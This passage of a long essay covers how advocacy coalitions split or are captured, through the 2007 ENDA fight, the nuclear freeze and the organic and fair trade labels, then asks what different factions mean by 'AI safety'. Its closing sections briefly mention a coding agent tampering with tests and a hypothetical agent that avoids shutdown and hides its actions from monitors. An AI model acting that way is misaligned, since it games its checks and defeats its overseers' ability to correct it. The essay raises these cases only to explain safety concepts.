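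Within 48 hours, more than 100 organisations formed United ENDA to campaign only for the original bill, according to The Advocate's *Banding Together* (2007). Membership later grew to several hundred. Some of their lawyers argued that the narrow bill was also weaker for gay people, because an employer could claim to have fired a man for seeming effeminate rather than for being gay. Gay groups therefore had their own reason to refuse it, in addition to loyalty.

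The Human Rights Campaign, the richest and best-connected gay rights group in Washington, did not join. Weeks earlier its president, Joe Solmonese, had told a transgender conference that the organisation would oppose any bill that was not fully inclusive. At first the group neither supported nor opposed the narrow bill. By November, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Treating American Workers Fairly* (2007) listed the group among the bill's supporters, along with the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, the country's main civil rights coalition, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

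Two of these organisations had been part of the ADA campaign. The Leadership Conference had been one of the disability groups' most important allies, and the Human Rights Campaign had taken part under its earlier name, the Human Rights Campaign Fund. Young describes how the Fund's director wept at the White House meeting in 1990 when disability groups stood by people with AIDS. In 2007 the organisation accepted a bill that left out transgender people. Its leaders had changed, and nobody had renewed the ADA coalition's pledge for a different bill with different allies.

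The House passed the narrow bill on 7 November 2007 by 235 votes to 184. Baptist News Global counted 200 Democrats and 35 Republicans in favour. Only a few Democrats voted against it because it left out transgender people. The Human Rights Campaign's *U.S. House Takes Historic Step by Passing the Employment Non-Discrimination Act* noted that neither chamber had passed such protections before, and quoted Solmonese celebrating "the making of civil rights history". Lambda Legal's *ENDA We Can Do Better* called the vote both historic and disappointing.

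Grossman (2007), in *The House Passes the Employment Non-Discrimination Act of 2007*, called the House vote a limited, symbolic victory and said President George W. Bush would probably veto the bill. The Senate never voted on it, so the Human Rights Campaign had damaged its relations with most of the movement for a bill that protected nobody. One defence of its choice is that a first successful vote can make the next one easier, and few major civil rights laws pass at the first attempt.

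Later versions of the bill covered gender identity, as United ENDA had demanded. The Senate passed one in 2013, but the House did not vote on it. Transgender and gay workers gained federal protection together in 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that the existing ban on sex discrimination covered both. United ENDA probably helped keep transgender people in the later bills, though public attitudes were changing too. Gay workers lost very little when United ENDA refused the narrow bill, because that bill had almost no chance of becoming law. The choice would have been harder if Bush had been willing to sign it.

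### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980 with a simple demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. Pacifists could support this as a first step towards disarmament, arms-control experts as a way to keep the balance stable, and local officials because they wanted the money spent on other things. Like the landmine ban, it was an incompletely theorized agreement. The landmine campaigners could go ahead without the most powerful armies, but a mutual freeze needed both Washington and Moscow.

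The campaign's greatest success in Congress came on 4 May 1983, when the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. By then its supporters had accepted changes that made it much less definite. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it asked negotiators to pursue an "immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze", but also to decide "when and how" to achieve one while maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that a late change would also have ended any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a specified time. Illinois Issues (1983) concluded that the final text neither endorsed President Reagan's arms policy nor completely rejected it.

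Twenty days later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The two majorities add up to 517 votes in a House of 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the money for the missile.

These members did not necessarily contradict themselves. The resolution asked for a mutual freeze, so it did not forbid any American weapon until the Soviet Union agreed. A member could support it and still believe, as Reagan argued, that Moscow would negotiate seriously only if the United States was building new missiles. But many campaigners had supported the freeze to stop weapons like the MX. During the debate Representative Edward Markey, a leading supporter of the freeze, told Reagan's allies, "We don't want to build them" (quoted in Papers Past's *Decks cleared for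 N-arms freeze plea*).

Reagan also made rival offers that appealed to the less radical supporters. He called the resolution's final text "greatly improved" but rejected it and promised to negotiate reductions instead (Reagan Library (1983)). A commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended deploying the MX missile, developing a smaller one and making new arms-control proposals. Reagan then presented the House's May vote as support for this whole package, including fewer nuclear weapons.

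In October he adopted an idea called "build-down", under which each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one of certain types. At a ratio of two to one, a country that deployed 100 new warheads would have to retire 200 old ones, so its arsenal would shrink by 100 while it kept building. Freeze supporters who mainly wanted fewer warheads might prefer this to a freeze, which would leave the total unchanged, but those who feared accurate new missiles would think it much worse. Both groups had been able to support the campaign's precise demand without settling which of them had the better reason for it.

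The MX votes suggest that the movement still had some influence. In December 1982, soon after elections in which many voters backed the freeze, the House voted 245 to 176 to delete $988 million for the missile (Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751*). That majority was gone by May, after the Scowcroft commission reported. In July an attempt to cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 missiles failed narrowly, by 220 votes to 207 (The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping*, 1983). But the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn, and in November 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one.

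The movement's organisations also argued among themselves. In an ethnographic study of groups in Austin, Texas, *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), the sociologist Robert Benford found that they disagreed over what caused the nuclear danger, what to do about it, and how to present the case to the public. Some groups, for instance, wanted to talk about the underlying causes of the arms race, while others did not. Benford concluded that such disputes could help a movement as well as harm it. The study covers activists in one city, so it cannot explain why members of Congress voted for the MX.

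### Does solidarity win?

| Coalition | Who could accept the offer alone | Pledges and habits of trust | What refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability groups, 1990 | Nearly every group except those for people with HIV | An explicit pledge, weekly meetings and one negotiator | About seven weeks' delay and some risk of losing the law |
| Gay and transgender groups, 2007 | Groups for gay, lesbian and bisexual people | A promise by the largest group, which it broke | Little, since the bill was unlikely to become law |
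| Freeze supporters, 1983 | Moderates who wanted arms talks or smaller arsenals | A shared demand, but no binding pledge on new missiles | For members of Congress, the charge of weakening the US position in talks |

The ADA is limited evidence that coalitions win if they stick together, because the disability groups had unusually favourable conditions as well as a clear pledge, which they kept under pressure when HIV was at stake. The Senate had already passed the bill by 76 votes to 8, and the president had promised to sign it. Colker writes that, unlike other major civil rights laws, the ADA faced no serious opposition. The separate-deal condition therefore favoured waiting for the full bill, since the chance of a joint victory was high.

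Yet support for the bill did not mean support for the coalition's position on HIV. A House majority had voted for the Chapman amendment, and in June only 40 senators had backed a motion to block it. The coalition probably benefited from both the bill's popularity and its own unity. Many politicians wanted to pass the ADA, so they had a lot to lose if disability groups turned against it, and the groups' unity made that threat believable. Nobody knows whether the groups would have carried it out, because, as Wright and West acknowledge, Hatch's compromise spared the coalition a final test.

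United ENDA also held together remarkably well, but its threat was weaker because House leaders could pass the narrow bill without its support and had the country's largest gay rights group on their side. Who made the offer also mattered. Opponents of the 1990 bill and the restaurant industry wanted the exception, and the bill's leading sponsors resisted it, whereas in 2007 ENDA's own sponsors removed gender identity. A coalition can ask its allies in Congress to block an opponent's amendment, but it has much less power when those allies are making the offer.

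The disability coalition also shows that a group can break a pledge of solidarity and still win. It accepted the exclusion of transgender people in 1989 and got the ADA a year later. Feldblum still thinks the bargain was necessary, because the alternative was to exclude about 50 conditions. But the exclusion was still harming transgender people decades later. Courts eventually ruled that it did not cover gender dysphoria, the distress that can result from a mismatch between a person's body and gender identity. The Trump administration has since proposed a rule that would exclude gender dysphoria, citing the wording advocates accepted in 1989. This time, Luterman reports, disability groups are opposing the exclusion.

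## What predicted a split, and what predicted capture?

The disability coalition had a pledge, a popular bill and a president who had promised to sign it, so we can't tell from its history alone which of these kept it together. Researchers can learn more by comparing many coalitions, but most who do so study why groups join forces or whether they win, and few study why allies break up. The research on capture consists mainly of histories of single movements.

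### Why groups join and why they leave

Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, reviewed research on coalitions in many kinds of movement, from labour and environmental campaigns to white supremacism. They identified five influences on whether a coalition forms: personal ties between the groups, how the groups are organised, their ideology and identity, the political environment, and money and staff time. The same influences affect how long a coalition lasts, as do the trust and commitment allies develop by working together.

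Groups often unite against a shared threat and may separate when it seems to go away. The review cites Heaney and Rojas, who found that an American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many Democrats had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem. In Wisconsin, a network of unions and environmental groups lasted ten years while the unions provided staff and communications, then collapsed as that support declined and old differences resurfaced.

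An existing disagreement can also become more important. Feminists for Life already opposed abortion when it worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and violence against women. After the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, abortion became a central issue for feminists, and Feminists for Life had trouble finding partners because of its position.

Most of this research treats a shared ideology as important. Haydu's study of the late nineteenth-century American clean food movement is an exception. The Farmers' Alliance blamed eastern big business for adulterated food, temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households. Haydu concluded that these different readings "helped make a broader coalition possible". Van Dyke and Amos suggest that loose alliances can tolerate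 such differences, while groups that meet often and plan together need a closer fit. If so, a shared word becomes riskier as allies move from signing letters to drafting a bill, although meeting more often also gives them more chances to build trust.

Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. These were "event coalitions", which form around one protest rather than lasting for years. Common interests and a common way of presenting the issue were necessary but not sufficient. The groups' representatives also had to expect to benefit from pooling resources, and to make believable promises to deliver their share and settle disputes. By including failed attempts, Levi and Murphy avoided a weakness of most coalition histories, which begin with a coalition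 that already exists. Believable promises probably matter even more in lasting coalitions, where an ally may get a tempting offer years after giving its word.

*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a 2025 review by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, covers 80 political science articles. Sixteen of them tested a total of 77 hypotheses about why an individual group joins a lobbying coalition, and 57 were supported. Among the hypotheses tested often, the most consistently supported was that weaker groups are more likely to join, with support in 11 of 12 tests. But the opposite hypothesis, that stronger groups are more likely to join, was supported in five of seven. Political similarity was supported less consistently, in seven of 11 tests, which fits Haydu's account. These counts do not show how large any effect was, and researchers may be less likely to publish a hypothesis that failed.

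### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

A coalition of unlike groups can show politicians that a measure has broad support, but its members may find it harder to cooperate. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) tested how these effects balance in 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Success meant getting the policy the coalition wanted, and diversity meant the range of social and economic interests among its members. Diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little.

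This could be a problem for broad coalitions after they win a law. Attention often falls just as a regulator starts writing the detailed rules that determine much of what the shared word means in practice. This is an extrapolation, because Junk compared different issues, not stages of the same issue.

Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, and coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. The last result seems to contradict Junk's, but it concerns coalitions in general, whereas Junk compared diverse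 coalitions with uniform ones. The settings also differ, since American agencies have to consider written comments even on rules that attract almost no attention.

Geoff Lorenz examined an earlier stage, when committees of the US Congress decide which bills to consider. In more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, committees were more likely to consider those with support from a wide range of industries and causes. Large but uniform coalitions had no such advantage, and neither did those that gave a lot to election campaigns. Lorenz argues that committees want to know whether a bill can pass, and diverse support is a sign that it can. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* presents the same research in the context of a Congress in which different parties control the two chambers, when information about whether a bill can pass is especially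 useful. But a committee can consider a bill without it becoming law, as happened with KOSA.

Diverse partners may matter most to groups with little money. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argues from the history of American welfare reform that organisations representing poor people make up for scarce resources by lobbying with partners unlike themselves. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, found that groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor were more likely to advocate for members with several disadvantages when they lobbied in coalitions. But it was having diverse and well-funded partners, not just working in a coalition, that made this advocacy influential.

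Even without bribery or deception, such partners can change what a group asks for. Van Dyke and Amos cite research on the Ogoni people of Nigeria, who emphasised pollution and economic exploitation over their main goals of indigenous rights and autonomy in order to win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International.

All of these studies measure only associations. Groups may join a diverse coalition because its bill already looks likely to pass, in which case the coalition gets credit for popularity it didn't create. Pritoni and colleagues also report that studies disagree on whether groups in coalitions have more influence.

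### Coalition governments

Political scientists know more about why coalition governments end, because their start and end dates are recorded. Greene (2016), in *Working Through the Issues*, analysed 299 coalition governments in 24 European democracies between 1945 and 2010. They lasted 737 days on average, though this varied widely. Greene measured disagreement as the distance on a left–right scale between a government's leftmost and rightmost parties, and combined it with a measure of how many issues the parties had campaigned on.

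That second measure is an "effective number" of issues, which takes account of how evenly a party spreads its attention. If a party devotes a share *pᵢ* of its election programme to issue *i*, the effective number is

exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

A party that gives equal space to four issues scores 4. One that gives 70% of its space to one issue and 10% to each of three others scores about 2.6. The governments in the sample averaged 17.1, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

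Greene expected parties with broad programmes to survive disagreement better because they can trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. The coefficients in one of the simpler models support this. For parties with programmes one standard deviation narrower than average, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with about a 36% higher risk of the party ending at any given time. For parties with programmes one standard deviation broader than average, the same increase was associated with about a 7% lower risk.

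Greene's further tests contradicted that model's assumption that these effects stay the same throughout a government's life. In models that let the effects vary, broad programmes at first made the government more likely to be replaced by another coalition, but began to help after about two years. By the end of the third year, in governments with high disagreement, they reduced the risks of replacement and of an early election by just over half. Greene's explanation is that parties make the easy compromises first and need room to bargain when only the hard ones remain.

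If the same is true of advocacy coalitions, a harmonious first year is weak evidence that allies will agree on a bill. A coalition with several demands may also last longer than one with a single demand, because it can offer each ally something, as in the example with ten measures. But the analogy is loose, because parties in government fear losing their ministries, whereas a charity can usually leave a campaign just by announcing it.

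### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies can benefit from a moral campaign without changing what it asks for. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle used laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as an example. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they could sell more when the legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. The Baptists also had a reason to make sure the police enforced the law. Without needing to meet, the two groups had what amounts to an incompletely theorized agreement, except that the bootleggers kept their reason quiet.

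A firm's interest often shows more in how a rule works than in the rule's stated aim. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes such a case. Power stations could reduce sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the western United States or by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Under a simple limit on emissions, many new plants would have bought western coal. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal and the miners' union joined environmental groups in supporting a rule that made new plants remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. Plants that burned western coal would then need scrubbers too, so they had less reason to buy it. The book argues that the rule cost far more than necessary and could even make the air dirtier in some places, because expensive new plants gave utilities a reason to keep old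 ones running.

The environmental groups got a strict rule, and some of them preferred scrubbers anyway. So the fact that a company profits from a rule is weak evidence of capture. Almost any rule makes money for someone, as age limits do for vendors of age checks. A better test is whether the campaigners would have chosen the same form of the rule if the company had not been involved.

The theory also gives a reason to be cautious about diverse coalitions. Politicians treat support from unlike groups as a sign of broad agreement. But when a company donates to a charity, the charity may come to share the company's view without noticing any pressure, and its support for the company may still look independent.

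### Stages of co-optation

Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen (2005) described how a movement can gradually lose control of its idea. They studied community mediation in the United States, where volunteers in the 1970s set up neighbourhood centres to help people settle disputes without going to court. Some founders wanted communities to rely less on the legal system in general.

In Coy and Hedeen's model, officials first engage with the movement, then adopt its language and methods and invite its members to take part in official programmes. Members who accept gain resources, but their work shifts towards what the institution needs. Eventually laws, professional standards and funding rules make the new arrangement routine. Courts, for instance, valued mediation as a way to reduce their caseloads, and sent mediation centres cases and money. As the centres came to depend on both, they found it harder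 to offer an alternative to the courts.

The history of "sustainability" follows a similar course, as companies moved from the margin of the UN summits to the centre. But it is hard to predict capture from the early stages, because successful cooperation begins in the same way. A movement that wants officials to adopt its ideas cannot count every adoption as a defeat. Coy and Hedeen also based their model on only one movement. Even there, the courts gave access to mediation to many people who would never have visited an independent centre.

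### Organic and fair trade labels

Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard (2010) compared organic farming and fair trade, two movements that had put their definitions in writing. Both used labels to tell shoppers that a product met certain standards. Once labeled products began to sell well, they attracted large food companies. Jaffee and Howard describe how these companies then took part in setting and revising the standards, in ways that made them easier to meet.

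In the United States, a 1990 law gave the Department of Agriculture the job of defining "organic". The department's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiation or sewage sludge. It received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule excluded all three. The movement did less well when fewer people were paying attention. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower from Maine, won a court ruling against synthetic ingredients in processed organic food. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic companies, then lobbied Congress, which changed the law to allow these ingredients. The contrast is consistent with Junk's finding that broad coalitions do better on issues that attract a lot of attention, though two episodes cannot confirm it.

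Fair trade standards, which no government controlled, guaranteed small farmers a minimum price. The American certifier, TransFair USA, collected fees from the companies that used its label, so it earned more when large companies bought more certified products. In 2000, Starbucks agreed to sell certified coffee as campaigners prepared to protest at its shops. It could still buy mostly uncertified coffee, whereas the small firms that had pioneered fair trade often sold only certified coffee.

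In 2011, a year after Jaffee and Howard's article appeared, the certifier, by then called Fair Trade USA, announced it would leave the international Fairtrade system. It wanted to certify coffee from large plantations, but the international system certified only coffee from small farmers' organisations. Fair Trade USA argued that plantation workers were poor too and deserved the benefits. Farmers' organisations and some of the pioneering firms replied that cooperatives would lose sales to plantations, which could supply big buyers more easily.

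Critics also regarded this split as capture. It worked like a separate deal, because companies and some plantation workers stood to gain while small farmers faced new competition. But Fair Trade USA's argument had some merit, since anyone who took "fair trade" to mean better conditions for the rural poor could sincerely support the change, though those who took it to mean support for small farmers could not.

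### The cases compared

The table compares ten cases on seven possible predictors. "No" means only that the histories contain no clear sign of the predictor. An "outside body" is a regulator, an international organisation or a certifier with the authority to decide what the word means in practice.

| Case | Result | No measure acceptable to all | Separate deal on offer | One ally much richer | Outside body fixes the definition | Money from the regulated industry | Common opponent lost | Agreed list of demands |
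|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Partial capture, later a small split | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human security | Faded as its meaning narrowed | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Landmine ban | Held and won | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Online safety, UK | Split over the ban, still cooperating | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
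| Online safety, US | Split over the House bill | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Disability rights, 1990 | Held on HIV, gave up transgender people | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Gay and transgender rights, 2007 | Largest group left, most others held | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze | Supporters in Congress divided | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
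| Organic food, US | Standards partly weakened | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fair trade, US | Split, with claims of capture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The most common predictor of a split is a separate deal. Six coalitions clearly received one, and five of them divided in some way. The sixth, the disability coalition, refused to abandon people with HIV but had already accepted the exclusion of transgender people. A coalition can also decline without a deal, as the human security coalition did when Canada's government changed.

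Whether allies had a measure they could all accept seemed important in the example with ten measures, but it predicts almost nothing in these cases. Nearly every coalition that split had such a measure. Gay and transgender groups agreed on the original 2007 bill, and British charities and parents' groups agreed on restricting harmful features, but legislators were voting on something else. Who chooses the proposal and when they put it to a vote may therefore matter more than how far the allies' aims overlap.

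Sustainability, organic food and fair trade were captured, and each had a much richer business partner, an outside body that controlled the definition, and money from the companies concerned. No other case clearly had all three. An outside body does not cause capture by itself, and it can sometimes help a movement. The Department of Agriculture had to take comments on its draft organic rule, which gave opponents a chance to defeat the worst parts. Hatch's compromise settled the dispute over the disability law by leaving the list of diseases to the health secretary.

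Money is harder to interpret, because companies may fund a movement that is already moving toward their position. Funding is also part of the usual evidence for calling something capture, so the connection in the table is partly circular. The money need not come from industry. In the human security coalition, governments paid for most of the work and then agreed on a meaning that protected their own authority.

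Losing a common opponent was not clearly a factor in any of the cases compared here, though it broke up the anti-war coalition that Heaney and Rojas studied. The British charities and the gay and transgender groups still had the same opponents when they fell out. An agreed list of demands helped the landmine campaign and the disability groups, but it did not save the 2007 coalition or stop members of Congress from voting for both the freeze and a new missile. The organic and fair trade labels had more detailed standards than any of the other movements, but these did not protect them, because whoever has the authority to revise a standard can weaken it.

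### How far to trust the comparison

Seven yes-or-no predictors allow 128 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The cases are also not independent. The Human Rights Campaign took part in both the 1990 and 2007 campaigns, and the landmine ban helped create the human security coalition.

The cases in the table are also unusual. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes, 2025) surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 American states and found that coalitions tend to have ten members or fewer, whereas United ENDA had several hundred. Famous quarrels leave letters, votes and interviews, but a small coalition that quietly gets a clause into a bill may leave almost no record. The table therefore cannot show how often coalitions split, and it may exaggerate the danger of separate deals if many groups refuse them without telling anyone.

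Hindsight also affects the coding. Someone who knows that companies came to dominate the language of sustainability will easily see the partnerships of 2002 as the loss of an opponent. If the companies had accepted strict rules, the same partnerships would look like persuasion. In a fairer test, people who did not know the outcome would code documents written before the decisive vote.

Staying together is also an imperfect measure of success. *Queer Alliances* (2017), a doctoral thesis, examines how far grassroots coalitions of LGBTQ, labour and immigrant groups serve their more marginalised members. A coalition can last for years because those members have stopped raising demands that would divide it. The Ogoni seem to have kept their international partners this way.

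Some splits help the cause, because a movement's more extreme groups (its "radical flank") can increase support for its moderates. Herbert Haines (1984) traced donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970, and found that moderate groups received more outside money as radical ones became prominent. Donors and officials may have found the moderates more acceptable by comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, using the animal rights and climate movements. Reading about a faction with radical tactics increased support for a moderate faction in the same movement, but reading about one with radical demands alone did not.

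Radical flanks do not always help a movement. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found no overall benefit from armed groups fighting for the same cause. Campaigns with such groups tended to have lower public participation, which made success less likely. Former allies may also become harder to reconcile. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (Leifeld and Brandenberger, 2025) describes how political actors adopt beliefs from their own side and move away from their opponents' beliefs, which hardens the division.

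In the 2007 split, United ENDA acted in some ways like a useful radical flank, since later bills included what it had held out for. But a moderate group that settles for less can also let politicians say they have dealt with the problem, and leave the others with nobody in the negotiations. Much depends on whether the group that accepts the first offer keeps working for the allies it left out.

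## What do AI safety's allies and governments mean by "safety"?

The founders of organic farming and fair trade lost some control of those terms once others had the authority to set the standards. Governments gained similar authority over "AI safety" in 2023, when they began using the phrase in the names of summits and public institutes. They began dropping it from those names in 2025.

### Where the phrase came from

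*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces AI safety to the mid-2000s, when some researchers began to worry about future machines far more capable than people. They wanted such machines to share human values and stay under human control. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents in machine learning. It covered how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task, how to let it explore without doing anything dangerous, and how to supervise it when people cannot check all its work. It treated protection against attackers as a separate but related field.

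Others describe the history differently. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an April 2023 guide, says "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thinks academics and companies' trust and safety teams defined the subject broadly from the start.

AI safety and AI ethics mostly draw on different research rather than the single accepted exemplar that Gallie required, so each can accuse the other of taking the word "safety" from it. The 2016 paper on accidents is perhaps the closest to a shared exemplar, because a biased decision can also be an accident.

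Governments did not settle what "safety" means. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit and launched an AI Safety Institute. According to Nelson, the institute's announcement narrowed "safety" to technical issues with future advanced AI. Around the same time, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech that covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers. A year later, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network "to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

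### Was the broad meaning a mistake?

In March 2024 the journalist Reed Albergotti argued that broadening the meaning of "AI safety" was risky (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade and wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk, thought people worried about deepfakes should just talk about deepfakes.

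Albergotti compared the new American institute, whose mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, to a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and reduce carbon emissions. No agency could do all of this well. There was also a political danger that conservatives angry about pictures like those from Google's Gemini model, which had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI". The article also reflects its time in treating AI as automation and truly intelligent software as something for the future.

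Yudkowsky guessed that AI bias researchers were broadening the word "safety" in order to stop work on preventing extinction. Albergotti's own reporting suggests that the word broadened at least partly because companies and agencies were combining existing teams. Google, for example, had just moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team.

The reply to Albergotti is that severe and everyday harms have some of the same causes and remedies. Nelson wrote in *Science* that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy. On this view, a company that releases a discriminatory product because nobody outside can stop it might release a catastrophic one for the same reason.

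The two problems also share technical causes. Developers often train a system on something they can measure in place of what they want. A system trained to copy a bank's past loan decisions may also copy past discrimination, and a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Independent testing, incident reporting and legal power to stop a release could help with both problems.

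But the work differs. An auditor can look for biased lending by comparing approval rates between groups, while testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists and secrecy. Albergotti therefore has a good case against giving every task to the same staff, but a weaker one against a single law that makes companies test for both.

### What each group means now

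Gage's *AI Factions*, a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute and updated through 2026, divides American AI politics into six camps and lists what "safety" means to four of them. The AI safety camp means extinction risk, the AI ethics camp means bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters mean the safety of children. The "Tech Right", the investors and executives who oppose most regulation, take it to mean regulatory capture in disguise.

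That last entry is an accusation rather than a definition. The Tech Right thinks that established companies support safety rules because smaller rivals will find them harder to follow. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic gave $40 million to a leading group that campaigns for rules on AI, according to the November edition of the guide, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). But, as with scrubbers on power stations, a company's possible gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture.

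The two camps without an entry are the AI populists, who focus more on who controls AI than on what it can do, and the pragmatists, who work on the text of bills. Replacing the word "safety" would not remove the ambiguity. Gage finds that AI safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

Other guides divide the field differently. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) lists people worried about the far future, people worried about present harms, and people interested mainly in business or national security. The biggest difference between the two lists is that Gage adds populists of left and right. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* explains surprising alliances, such as the one between Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren, by people's worldviews about AI. Gage's emphasis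 on power may explain this alliance better, because two people can disagree about what AI will become and still distrust the companies that make it. Justen works for an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, and discloses that this funder is itself a major player in the field.

The table is based on these guides and the groups' positions on particular laws. Some entries in the last column are inferred from what a group supports.

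| Group | Harm in view | Preferred measure | Measure it would oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Extinction, loss of control, catastrophic misuse | Binding rules and tests for the most advanced models | Overriding state AI laws without strong federal rules |
| AI ethics groups | Bias, discrimination, surveillance | Protection of rights, checks on systems already in use | Removing bias from a public institute's work |
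| Child-protection groups | Abuse, self-harm, harmful product design | Duty of care and, for many, age checks | Legal immunity for companies |
| Privacy and free-speech groups | Surveillance, data theft, censorship | Encryption, less data collection | Mandatory age checks |
| Unions | Job loss, monitoring, unpaid use of members' work | Consent and payment for training data, among others | For building trades, a halt to data centres |
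| Left-wing AI populists | Concentrated wealth and power | Antitrust action, a halt to data centres | Overriding state AI laws |
| Right-wing populists | Harm to children, families, jobs and communities | Limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centres | Overriding state AI laws |
| Security agencies | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Releasing models without such tests |
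| Tech Right | Lost innovation, falling behind China | One light federal law | Separate state laws |

Some groups want what others oppose. Many child-protection groups want age checks that privacy groups reject, and a halt to data centres would mean fewer jobs for construction workers. Preemption of state AI laws is the measure with the most opponents. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the populist right's worries about jobs, families and the power of big technology companies. In 2025 those worries helped bring the populist right into what Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* calls a rare alliance with left-wing Democrats, union leaders and religious conservatives against a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

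This was an easy kind of incompletely theorized agreement. The allies could reject the moratorium without choosing which state laws they wanted instead, so they did not need to agree on what "safety" meant.

### Safety and security

Some researchers want to make "safety" more precise by separating it from "security". Lin and colleagues define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. In their example, a sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, so that the receiver can recalculate the number and detect accidental corruption from noise on the line. An attacker can defeat this by changing the message and attaching a new checksum to match, so detecting attacks requires a code that depends on a secret key.

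By these definitions, a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic may still be insecure if hackers can take control of it, and a medical system that is secure against data theft can be unsafe because it gives some patients worse advice. Lin and colleagues therefore put bias and extinction under the same heading, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. In practice, safety and security also depend on each other, since a hacker can cause a crash and a badly trained chatbot is easier to manipulate.

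The distinction is hardest to apply to loss of control. Suppose an AI agent learns during training to avoid shutdown and starts hiding its actions from the people who monitor it. Its developers did not intend this, so it is a safety problem. But the monitors have to plan for an opponent that adapts to their defences, as they would for a hacker.

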